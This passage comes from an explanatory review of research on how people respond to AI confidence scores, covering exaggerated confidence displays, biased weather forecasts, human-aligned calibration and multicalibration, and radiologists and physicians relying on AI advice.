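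From 246 participants, Vodrahalli and colleagues built a model of how people take advice, in two steps. The first step predicts the probability $p$ that a person moves the pointer at all, which people did about half the time. The second predicts how far they move it, $\Delta$. If $r_1$ is the person's first response, then

$$\text{final response} = \begin{cases} r_1 & \text{with probability } 1-p \\ r_1 + \Delta & \text{with probability } p \end{cases}$$

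Both steps use small neural networks whose inputs include the person's first response, the AI's advice, and details such as age and education.

The researchers then looked for the version of the AI's confidence that would give the best final responses according to this model. They worked with log odds, written $A$, which are positive when the AI favours one answer and negative when it favours the other. The confidence shown is

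$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A| + \beta)}}$$

The first parameter, $\alpha$, multiplies the log odds, so it has the most effect on answers the AI already clearly favours. The second, $\beta$, adds a fixed amount to the log odds, which sets a minimum for the confidence shown. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the confidence doesn't change. With $\beta = 1$, the lowest confidence shown is about 73%, even for an answer the AI barely prefers.

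| Original confidence | Shown with α = 2, β = 0 | Shown with α = 1, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 74% |
| 60% | 69% | 80% |
| 80% | 94% | 92% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% |

These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are only examples. The researchers chose the real ones to minimise the predicted log loss, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. They therefore wanted the formula to make people's final beliefs accurate, and to make people follow the AI more often only where that improved accuracy. The best fit had a large $\beta$, so the confidence shown jumped as soon as the AI leaned either way. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that people ignore advice unless its confidence reaches a certain level.

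### What the exaggeration achieved

In the main test, the researchers recruited 50 new American participants for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration increased the gain in accuracy on nearly all the tasks, and it helped more on paintings and cities than on sarcasm and income.

They then tried the same formula, without retuning it, on 50 British participants for each of the two tasks where it had worked best. With exaggerated confidence, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities, or 5.2 points higher overall. People also moved their pointer 14 percentage points more often. Only about 25 people saw each version of each task, so the figures for single tasks are rough, but the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant when the researchers combined the British and American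 results (p = 0.009).

A smaller experiment, with 100 Americans and the paintings, helps show where the gain came from. Besides the original and exaggerated confidence, it included two versions that showed the same confidence for every answer and so gave no information about which answers were doubtful.

| Confidence shown | People | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
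| Original | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Exaggerated by the formula | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% |
| Always 75% | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% |
| Always 97.5% | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% |

The constant values did about as well as the formula, even after adjustment for differences in people's first responses. The adjusted gains in accuracy were 19 points with the original confidence, 28.5 with the formula, and 26.5 and 29.1 with the two constants. On this task, people evidently benefited just by moving towards the AI's answers more often, without having to learn which ones to trust. Every group still ended well below the AI's accuracy of 90%.

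### Why it worked and when it would backfire

The AI was better than the participants on all four tasks, and with its original confidence they made only partial use of it.

| Task | People alone | AI | People after original advice | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% | 45% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% | 38% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 76.1% | 63% |
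| Income | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% | 44% |

People dating paintings were right 64% of the time on their own. Advice from an AI that was right 90% of the time closed less than half of that 26-point gap, so anything that pushed them towards the AI's answers would have helped.

The size of the benefit follows from a simple calculation. On a two-choice question, when the user and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. The AI is right and the user wrong more often than the reverse, and the difference between these two rates equals the difference between their accuracies. If exaggeration makes the user switch in an extra share $d$ of all disagreements, whether or not the AI is right, her accuracy changes by

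$$d \times (\text{AI's accuracy} - \text{user's accuracy})$$

With $d$ = 20%, she gains 5.3 points on paintings but only 1.1 on sarcasm. A specialist who judged incomes with 90% accuracy would lose 2.4 points from the same change. The paper's own simulations follow this pattern, with a predicted gain of 3.1 points when the AI was right 85% of the time, 1.9 at 79% and 0.7 at 75%. If that trend continued, the gain would disappear at an AI accuracy a little above 70%, close to people's accuracy without the AI.

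Some features of the experiment may have made people use the AI less than they otherwise would. The researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate on every task, which understated its accuracy on paintings and cities. The bonus formula printed in the paper also rewards only the first response, which participants gave before seeing the advice, so they may have had no financial reason to consider the advice carefully.

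The AI's original confidence may also have been too low on paintings. It was roughly calibrated over the four tasks together, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7 points, but it could still have been miscalibrated on any one of them. When confidence in wrong answers is counted as negative, the AI's average confidence was similar on all four tasks, although it was right much more often on paintings. It was most likely less sure of its painting answers than its accuracy warranted. If so, part of the "exaggeration" corrected this underconfidence, and designers could have made that correction honestly.

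Exaggeration would backfire with users who already trust an AI too much. The participants in the previous section who read language models' explanations mostly overestimated the models' accuracy, and the models are usually overconfident. People also misread confidence differently from task to task. In the dot-counting game described earlier, the average participant initially took "90%" almost at face value and trusted hesitant answers too much. A formula tuned on the painting task would have made those participants' beliefs less accurate.

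Even with the right users, the formula can make the AI's weakest advice look worth following. With a $\beta$ of 1, an answer that is 51% likely to be right would appear as 74%, although someone who is right 70% of the time would do better to ignore it. Vodrahalli and colleagues also calculate the best display for a hypothetical user who follows the AI only if its confidence is at least 10 percentage points higher than hers. This display exaggerates some values but leaves those between 45% and 55% unchanged, because the harm from false confidence there outweighs the benefit of persuading her. They point out that for some users the best display would understate the AI's confidence.

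Exaggeration also means that the AI makes more errors with high confidence. If an AI is right on 80 of 100 answers but shows 92% confidence in each, the user would expect eight errors and see 20. Nobody in the experiment saw these errors, so it couldn't measure the lasting caution that confident errors caused in the betting game. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how people adapt over time or test any experts. They also write that their AI could mislead users and that the method isn't currently suitable for practical use. Later in the paper, however, they argue that designers could use it if they had an accurate enough model of the user.

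### Forecasters who overstate the chance of rain

Weather forecasters have given the public biased probabilities for years. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 of the American broadcaster's forecasts with the actual weather at 42 places over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. The average frequency of rain, 18%, would have been a slightly better forecast for those days. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90%, however, were accurate enough to use as stated.

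The statistician Nate Silver, in a passage quoted by Econlib, says the exaggeration was deliberate. People blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic, but they treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Dr. Rose, a meteorologist at the channel, told Silver that "we'd probably be in trouble" if its forecasts had no bias.

Bickel and Kim, who also consulted Rose, give a more technical explanation. Forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the probability to match. The program seems to have treated all chances below 30% as nearly the same. Both explanations could be true, since a company has little reason to fix a fault that protects it from complaints.

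Vodrahalli and colleagues chose their formula in the painting experiment to make users more accurate, whereas the channel's exaggeration, according to Silver, protected the channel from blame. The exaggeration may also have suited viewers who hate being caught in the rain, but it can't suit everyone. Someone who cancels a picnic when the chance of rain is 15% or more would cancel on all the "20%" days, although about 94 in 100 of them stay dry. Someone who cancels only at 30% or more would be unaffected. If the channel showed 5% on those days, both could apply their own cut-offs.

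Biases like this also change, which makes them hard for users to correct. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. In the warmer half of the year, The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts were now less than one point too high on average, compared with about six points in the earlier study. Its forecasts for three to seven days ahead were too low on average. (These averages could still hide some exaggeration of small chances.)

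The government's National Weather Service gave forecasts that were too low by two to six points, partly because it usually didn't display small chances and the researchers counted a missing forecast as 0%. A viewer who had learned to discount the channel's rain forecasts would have made the government's less accurate by discounting them too. Bickel and colleagues doubt that many users would know how to correct forecasts.

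### When accurate confidence misleads a consistent user

Designers can also adapt confidence to the listener without exaggerating it. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* starts from the problem that an AI that is calibrated on average may be badly calibrated when the user feels sure, or when she feels unsure, as the two rain forecasts in the first section illustrated.

Let $H$ be the user's own confidence that something is the case, $B$ the AI's confidence, and $Y = 1$ mean that it is the case. The AI's confidence has human alignment if, whenever $h \le h'$ and $b \le b'$,

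$$P(Y=1 \mid H=h,\, B=b) \;\le\; P(Y=1 \mid H=h',\, B=b')$$

In words, if neither confidence goes down, the real probability doesn't go down either.

The paper calls a user rational if she never becomes less willing to act when her own confidence or the AI's rises. "Consistent" might be a better word, because such a user can still make avoidable mistakes. Suppose an inspector and an AI judge whether machine parts are faulty. The table divides 600 parts into six groups of 100 and shows how many in each are faulty. It adapts an example from the paper's proof.

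| Inspector's suspicion before seeing the AI | AI shows 40% | AI shows 50% | AI shows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | – | – |
| Medium | 20 | 80 | – |
| High | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. Of the 300 parts it marks "40%", 120 are faulty, and the other two columns also match their labels. The inspector's judgment is sensible too, since 20% of the parts are faulty when her suspicion is low, 50% when it is medium and 60% when it is high.

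In the "50%" column, parts are faulty less often when she is highly suspicious than when she is moderately suspicious. That could happen if these parts often have an alarming but harmless scratch. The best policy is to reject every group with 80 faulty parts and accept the others, which gives 480 right decisions out of 600. But she would then reject a "50%" part when moderately suspicious and accept one when highly suspicious, which a consistent user wouldn't do. The best consistent policy is to reject all the "50%" parts as well as those she highly suspects, which gives 420 right decisions. Calibrated confidence has therefore lowered her accuracy by 10 percentage points.

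With full information, she could learn the odd exception in the table. According to the paper, people are unlikely to discover such a rule, because it requires them to trust the AI less when it states more confidence, or themselves less when they feel surer. If the AI's confidence is aligned, some consistent policy is always best. If alignment fails by a small amount $\varepsilon$, a consistent policy can still come close to the best. When a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the loss is at most $2.5\varepsilon$, so violations of up to two percentage points mean at most five fewer right decisions in 100.

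### Calibrating within levels of the user's confidence

To obtain alignment, the paper proposes multicalibration, a method from research on fairness in which a model has to be calibrated within each of several groups as well as overall. Here the groups are the levels of the user's own confidence, so that for every level $h$ and every value $b$,

$$P(Y=1 \mid H=h,\, B=b) = b$$

If the AI's stated confidence is accurate however sure the user was, so that outcomes given 60% confidence happen 60% of the time, then higher stated confidence can't go with a less likely outcome, and alignment follows.

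The adjusted AI would show the inspector either 20% or 80%. It would now mark a part that it used to mark "50%" as "80%" if she was moderately suspicious and "20%" if she was highly suspicious. She could then reject every part marked "80%" and get all 480 right decisions without learning any exceptions. She must state her opinion before the AI shows its confidence, because the adjustment depends on it.

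Designers also need a record of past cases that includes the user's confidence, the AI's confidence and the outcome. The number of cases needed grows with the number of confidence levels, and halving the permitted error roughly quadruples it.

Data collected by Vodrahalli and colleagues give the theory some support. *Human-Aligned Calibration* analyses 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans on the four tasks. On average, people favoured an outcome more as the AI's confidence in it rose, however sure they had been themselves, as the theory assumes. The AI's confidence was closest to alignment on the city photographs, the only task where people with the AI separated the two possible answers better than the AI alone. But four tasks can't show that alignment caused this difference, since the tasks also differ in subject and in how much better the AI was than the participants.

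Alignment can't explain why exaggerated confidence helped people, although the paper presents it as an explanation. Alignment depends only on the order of the AI's confidence values, and the exaggeration formula preserves that order, so any misalignment in the original confidence was still there after exaggeration. A simpler explanation is that people didn't make full use of a much better adviser.

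### A test with playing cards

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, tested the proposal in a game with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The game then picked a card at random, and players stated how likely it was to be red and guessed its colour. After seeing the AI's confidence that the card was red, they could change their guess. They then won or lost a point and saw the picked card.

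The AI was calibrated by design. For each percentage it showed, one pile had somewhat more red cards than that and another had fewer by the same amount. The researchers changed the alignment by controlling which cards players saw. In the misaligned group, the visible cards pushed players' estimates past the AI's. For example, if the AI showed 60% for both a pile that was 70% red and one that was 50% red, the game's sampling rule would typically make the first look about 44% red and the second about 76% red. The player would then be surer of red when it was less likely. A second group saw cards biased in the opposite direction, and a third saw an unbiased selection.

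A fourth group saw the same kind of cards as the misaligned group, but with an adjusted AI. The researchers based the adjustment on data from 302 of the 703 players. They sorted past rounds into four levels by the player's confidence, then split each level into five bands by the AI's confidence. They replaced the AI's stated confidence with the actual share of red cards in the matching band.

The table shows the largest alignment error and the ECE that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reported. The largest alignment error is the most that the real probability fell when neither confidence had gone down.

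| Group | Largest alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Cards biased away from the AI's confidence | 10 points | 9.0 points |
| Unbiased cards | 6 points | 5.5 points |
| Cards biased towards the AI's confidence (misaligned) | 20 points | 3.6 points |
| Misaligned cards with adjusted AI | 12 points | 3.3 points |

The misaligned group had the best-calibrated AI of the first three groups. The remaining calibration errors probably come from rounding and chance. The adjustment almost halved the largest alignment error but hardly changed the expected calibration error (ECE), so a developer who monitored only calibration would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

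To remove the luck of the draw, the researchers counted a guess as right if it matched the majority colour of the pile. Compared with players in the misaligned group, those in the two better-aligned groups corrected a wrong first guess at least 15 percentage points more often and kept a right one one or two points less often.

That 15-point difference is hard to interpret because the groups saw different cards. In the misaligned group, the cards tended to mislead players in the same direction as the AI's error, so the AI disagreed with their wrong guesses less often. The difference may therefore partly reflect the benefit of an adviser whose mistakes differ from the player's. Misalignment also barely lowered the best score a consistent player could reach in this game, so the limit in the theory can't explain a gap this large.

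A better test compares the misaligned group with the group given the adjusted AI, since both saw the same kind of cards. Players with the adjusted AI did about two points better whether their first guess was right or wrong, though the evidence was strong for right guesses and weak for wrong ones. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the improvement moderate and expect more data and finer bands to increase it. For now, the experiment shows that adjusting an AI to the user's confidence can help a little without making the AI less calibrated.

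### How alignment affects learning

Users might gain more from alignment over time if it makes the AI easier to learn from. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a learner who makes $T$ decisions and finds out the truth after each one. It measures regret, the total shortfall compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start.

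Without alignment, the learner may have to treat every combination of her own confidence and the AI's as a separate problem. If she has 4 levels of confidence and the AI has 10, there are 40 combinations, and she can't draw certain conclusions about one from what happens in another. With perfect alignment, she needs only one cut-off on the AI's confidence for each of her 4 levels. Every outcome at one of her levels also helps her judge all the possible cut-offs for that level.

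Let $|\mathcal{H}|$ be the number of levels of her confidence and $|\mathcal{B}|$ the number of the AI's. In the hardest cases without alignment, regret grows at least as fast as the first expression below. With alignment, a suitable learning method keeps its growth within the second:

$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\,|\mathcal{B}|\,T} \qquad\qquad \sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\,T\log T}$$

The second expression, unlike the first, does not depend on how many confidence values the AI uses. After 1,000 decisions, it contains a factor of $\sqrt{\log 1000}$, or about 2.6. The corresponding factor in the first expression is $\sqrt{100} = 10$ if the AI uses 100 values, and about 3.2 if it uses 10. Both expressions leave out constants, so they show how regret grows rather than how many mistakes to expect, but the advantage of alignment should be greatest for an AI with a finely divided scale.

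Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the theory by running learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four tasks above. Algorithms that relied on the AI's confidence being in the right order had lower regret than one that didn't, even though none of the data was perfectly aligned. The exception was income prediction, where the order was wrong because the real probability didn't rise steadily with the AI's confidence.

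Algorithms did the learning in these tests, and the researchers don't claim that people learn the same way. In the dot-counting game, the reversed AI was the hardest for people to learn from, which is some evidence that order matters to human learners. The theory also requires the learner to find out what was true whichever decision she made. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave cases where a decision hides the outcome, such as when a college rejects an applicant, to future work.

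### How this differs from exaggeration

Exaggeration and multicalibration both change the displayed number depending on the user. Exaggeration works only if she takes the false number at face value or discounts it by the amount the designers expected. If she learns that a displayed 92% really means 80%, she can convert it back, which undoes the designers' correction. They would then have to exaggerate more or keep the formula secret. When a multicalibrated AI states 80%, it is right 80% of the time, including among the cases where she felt as sure as she does now. Explaining this method gives her no reason to discount the number, and may help her understand why the AI asks for her opinion first. A later section considers how this difference affects whether either practice is honest.

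The accuracy of multicalibration depends on the data used to fit it. If designers fit it to one group of people, the adjusted confidence could be wrong for a new user, who may mean something different by "very sure." Two users looking at the same case could also see different numbers. Both numbers can be accurate, because each describes a different set of cases, but users who compare them might think the system is broken. Asking users for their opinion before every answer would also be tiresome in ordinary chatbot conversations.

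Multicalibration also doesn't solve the problem that made exaggeration useful. Someone who gives too little weight to an AI that is right 90% of the time may still do so when its confidence is aligned. Designers could instead tell users how accurate the AI is on this kind of question and how accurate people like them usually are. In the speed-dating experiment described earlier, people mostly went by the AI's overall accuracy when the researchers disclosed it. The painting experiment didn't test this, because participants heard "about 80%" on every task. Comparing disclosure with exaggeration would show how much of the benefit of exaggeration designers could get by telling users that the AI is right 90% of the time and people are right 64% of the time.

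## Doctors who see an AI's confidence

Most of the people in the experiments so far were online volunteers judging photographs, puzzles or trivia. Doctors know far more about their subject, so they might be better at deciding when to follow an AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; experiment first reported in 2023) tested this with 227 professional radiologists. Seeing an AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

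### Chest X-rays with an AI's probabilities

The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, drawn from a set of 324. For each possible finding, such as an opacity in the lungs, they gave the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers randomly varied whether radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw the AI's probability for each finding. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, used only the X-ray. Its probability served as its stated confidence, so a value near 0% or 100% was a confident answer and one near 50% was an uncertain one.

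Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the opinions of five chest specialists as their standard. They counted a finding as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings, one in the lungs and one in the heart and the area around it.

Seeing the AI's probabilities brought the radiologists' own about 18% closer to the AI's, but no closer to the specialists' standard (100% if the finding was present, 0% if not). Without the AI or the clinical history, the average gap between a radiologist's probability and that standard was 22.6 points. The AI widened the gap by 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8, while the clinical history narrowed it by 0.9. A $120 bonus for accuracy, offered to randomly chosen radiologists, made no significant difference.

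The average combines gains and losses. The AI made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a finding was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This second pattern is weaker evidence, because a radiologist who gave an unusually low probability on one reading would tend to give a higher one on another even without an AI.

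The accuracy measure also penalises justified uncertainty. Suppose a finding is present in 20% of similar cases. A radiologist who always says 5% has an average gap of 23 points, while one who always says 20%, which is right, has a gap of 32. An AI that made radiologists appropriately less certain could therefore look harmful. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists' follow-up decisions also got worse when the AI was uncertain.

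Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case. They accounted for the cost of radiologists' time and for the fact that radiologists typically treated a missed finding as about twice as bad as a false alarm. The AI alone did better than a radiologist who could see its prediction when it was confident that a finding was absent, but radiologists did better than the AI when it was uncertain. The best policy therefore left most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist who couldn't see its prediction.

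### What goes wrong when a radiologist updates

The correct way to combine two sources of evidence is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds. Let $q$ be the radiologist's probability before she sees the AI's, and let $L$ be the strength of the AI's evidence: how many times more common such an AI output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. Agarwal and colleagues describe her final probability $p$ by

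$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log L + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A doctor who follows Bayes' rule gives both sources full weight ($b = d = 1$). She also measures $L$ only among patients whose X-rays look the same to her, because the AI may be reacting to something she has already taken into account.

The radiologists seemed to depart from this in two ways. They gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight ($b$ = 0.26) and their own nearly full weight ($d$ = 0.88). They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

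Two hypothetical patients illustrate the effects of these errors. If a missed finding is twice as bad as a false alarm, the radiologist should recommend follow-up when the probability of a finding is above one third.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Her probability before seeing the AI's | 20% | 30% |
| $L$ among patients whose X-rays look the same to her | 4 | 0.5 |
| $L$ among all patients | 4 | 2.5 |
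| Correct final probability | 50%: follow up | 18%: no follow-up |
| With independence assumed and full weight | 50%: follow up | 52%: follow up |
| With independence assumed and a weight of 0.26 | 26%: no follow-up | 35%: follow up |

For patient A, the AI has detected something the doctor missed. Before seeing its output, she puts the odds at 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4 would give even odds, or 50%. If she gives the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, she instead multiplies by $4^{0.26}$, or 1.43, and reaches 26%. She doesn't recommend follow-up, the same mistake she would have made without the AI.

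Patient B has an alarming shadow on the X-ray, and the AI gives a probability of 40%. That is higher than it gives most patients, so on its own it looks like evidence of disease. But suppose it usually gives about 70% when a shadow looks this bad. Its 40% is then a reason to worry less, and the correct probability falls from 30% to 18%. A radiologist who overlooks this raises hers to 35% and recommends follow-up, though she wouldn't have done so without the AI. (With her own evidence weighted at 0.88 instead of 1, the last row would read 30% and 38%, and the decisions would be the same.)

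Underweighting the AI therefore wastes good advice but doesn't by itself make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI, because the radiologist adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for someone who gives her own evidence full weight. Treating evidence that she and the AI share as independent can make her decisions worse, because she can then adjust in the wrong direction.

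The researchers sorted the radiologists' readings by how assuming independence would change the update. Negative numbers in the table mean a smaller gap from the specialists' standard.

| Update if the evidence is treated as independent | Share of readings | Actual effect of the AI | Effect with correct updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too large | 25% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
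| Right direction, possibly too large | 52% | +3.2 points | −1.0 point |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

Weighted by the share of readings, the actual effects almost cancel out (+0.2 points), while correct updating would have reduced the gap by about 7.7 points. Probably only part of that reduction would come from the AI, because recalibrating the radiologists' own probabilities reduced the gap by about 4 points without the AI. Those probabilities averaged 23%, although the findings were present in about 15% of cases.

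Online volunteers also gave too little weight to an AI that was better than they were, and exaggerating its confidence helped them. Doing the same with these radiologists would be riskier. They would follow the AI more when it provided new information, but their judgments would also move further in the wrong direction in cases like patient B's.

### Whether the radiologists misread the AI's numbers

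Another explanation, which Agarwal and colleagues leave open, is that radiologists updated sensibly but misunderstood what the AI's predictions meant. There is some reason to suspect this, because the AI seems to have overstated the chance of disease considerably. In the largest part of the experiment, its probabilities averaged about 31%, while by the specialists' standard the two main findings were present in about 16% and 13% of cases.

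The instructions gave radiologists little help in noticing the AI's bias. They included figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and said that it performed at or near expert level. A radiologist who believed the AI's probabilities would raise her own from 20% towards the AI's 30%, even if only 10% of patients with that prediction had the finding. Consistent with this, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised theirs on average, although correct updating would have lowered them.

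Some of the apparent double-counting may therefore be ordinary trust in the AI's biased probabilities. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because every radiologist who saw the AI's probabilities saw the same uncorrected ones. It is also unclear how much radiologists underweighted the AI's evidence. When the researchers recalibrated radiologists' own probabilities before fitting the model, the estimated weights became 0.60 for the AI's evidence and 0.64 for the radiologists' own, so radiologists appeared to favour their own judgment only slightly. The model that treats the evidence as independent still fitted best.

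### Wrong advice from language models

Doctors now also consult language models, which give them a written answer instead of a table of probabilities. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

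When a physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). When the physician was initially wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). These rates are close to those estimated for the online volunteers who saw logic-puzzle advice labelled "high confidence" (33% and 62%). The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the physicians' training clearly didn't make them immune to wrong advice.

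Much depended on whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported the model's answer.

| Physician's view of the passages | Adopted the model's right answer | Gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The physicians had good reason to use the passages this way. On questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 93% of the time when most of them saw support and 66% of the time when they didn't. As a two-level confidence signal, the majority's judgment has an AUC of about 0.70, at the low end of what language models' confidence achieves on factual questions. Such a signal improves decisions on average but will sometimes make a wrong answer look well founded.

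The study shows over-reliance but not an effect of biased confidence, since the model didn't state its confidence. It also can't show that the passages caused the over-reliance, because physicians rated them after seeing the model's answer. Those already convinced by the answer may have been more likely to think the passages supported it. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the quality of the passages and that the figures for wrong advice are based on few cases.

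Other studies report much lower rates of over-reliance, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. They switched from a right judgment to an AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. But the 560 include all the assessments on which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Counted the same way, the skin-disease study's rate would be 2% (17 of 736) rather than 35%. The experts switched from a wrong judgment to a right one only 29 times, so switching to the AI's judgment made them wrong more often than it made them right.

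Experience with a system may make doctors follow it more often. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was reliable, or they may have checked it less carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, which is mildly reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of whether the radiologists were right to agree.

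### A warning light for doubtful answers

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that comes closer to testing stated confidence. The researchers gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. In the control condition, physicians were offered the advice alone. In the other condition, they also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, and each piece of advice came with a numerical accuracy rating and a red-to-green traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

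Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This suggests that an informative warning can help doctors resist wrong advice, at least by the lenient standard of comparing a signal with no signal. But physicians got the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case rating together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped.

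The trial may also overstate how well the method works. Researchers had planted the errors, and other language models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would have made themselves. If all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, a wrong answer would get a green light. No group of physicians saw misleading lights, so the trial doesn't show how much harm they would do.

### The comparison nobody seems to have made

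No published trial appears to have given some clinicians accurate confidence scores and others biased ones for the same advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that a language model's assured tone makes doctors more likely to accept wrong advice, but found no studies that tested this directly.

Some models' stated confidence would be almost useless to a doctor. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on heart tracings from patients who might have a blocked artery. Gemini's average stated confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. For ChatGPT, the figures were 75.1% and 72.7%. Gemini's Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%. Given its high stated confidence, that score implies that Gemini was right only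 a little more than half the time. The study didn't test how doctors respond to the models' stated confidence.

An AI's output may also distort doctors' confidence in their own judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists reread mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, and their classification in only 9.7%. The study had no group that reread the images without the AI, so a second look alone might have had the same effect.

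The chest X-ray experiment could be adapted to test whether biased confidence causes radiologists to revise their assessments in the wrong direction when the AI is uncertain. One group would see the AI's original probabilities, another would see the same probabilities after recalibration, and a third would see only whether the AI had flagged a finding. If recalibration stopped radiologists from making these errors, that would point to biased confidence as the cause. If it didn't, double-counting would be the more likely explanation.

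## What honest reporting of uncertainty requires

If the developers of the chest X-ray AI had recalibrated its probabilities, radiologists would have seen numbers closer to the real frequency of disease instead of the ones the AI originally computed. Whether this would have made the AI more honest depends on what its stated confidence should match. It could match the model's internal confidence, which *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) calls faithfulness. It could match the model's accuracy, which is calibration. Or designers could choose the statement that gives the listener an accurate idea of how likely the answer is to be right.

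### Three demands that can conflict

Suppose a model is internally 90% confident in each of a group of answers, but only 60% of them are right. Each of the three statements below meets one demand and fails the other two.

| Stated confidence | Listener's belief | Faithful | Calibrated | Listener's belief accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% (takes it at face value) | Yes | No | No |
| 60% | 40% (takes off 20 points) | No | Yes | No |
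| 80% | 60% (takes off 20 points) | No | No | Yes |

All three demands hold together only if the model's internal confidence is accurate and the listener takes the statement at face value.

Yona and colleagues score faithfulness claim by claim. For a response $R$ that makes the claims $A_1, \dots, A_n$,

$$\text{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

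Decisiveness (dec) is the probability a reader would give a claim, judging only by its wording. Internal confidence (conf) is the share of 20 repeat answers that don't contradict the claim, as in the test described earlier. Suppose a model writes that Barack Obama is an American politician and adds, "I think he was born in 1961." The first claim is worded as certain and none of the repeat answers contradict it, so the gap is zero. A reader takes the second claim to be 60% likely, but 16 of the 20 repeat answers (80%) don't contradict it, so the gap is 20 points. The average gap is 10 points, so the response scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

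The researchers tested five models from OpenAI and Google on two sets of factual questions. Without special instructions, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When prompted to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on one set and 0.59 on the other, but only 0.53 and 0.54 when the prompt also included worked examples.

These scores give equal weight to every level of internal confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. A model that always sounded half sure would get 0.75, more than any of the models tested, although its hedges would carry no information. A higher score can therefore come from more hedging instead of better-placed hedging. (In the two high-scoring cases that the researchers plotted, decisiveness and internal confidence were only weakly correlated.)

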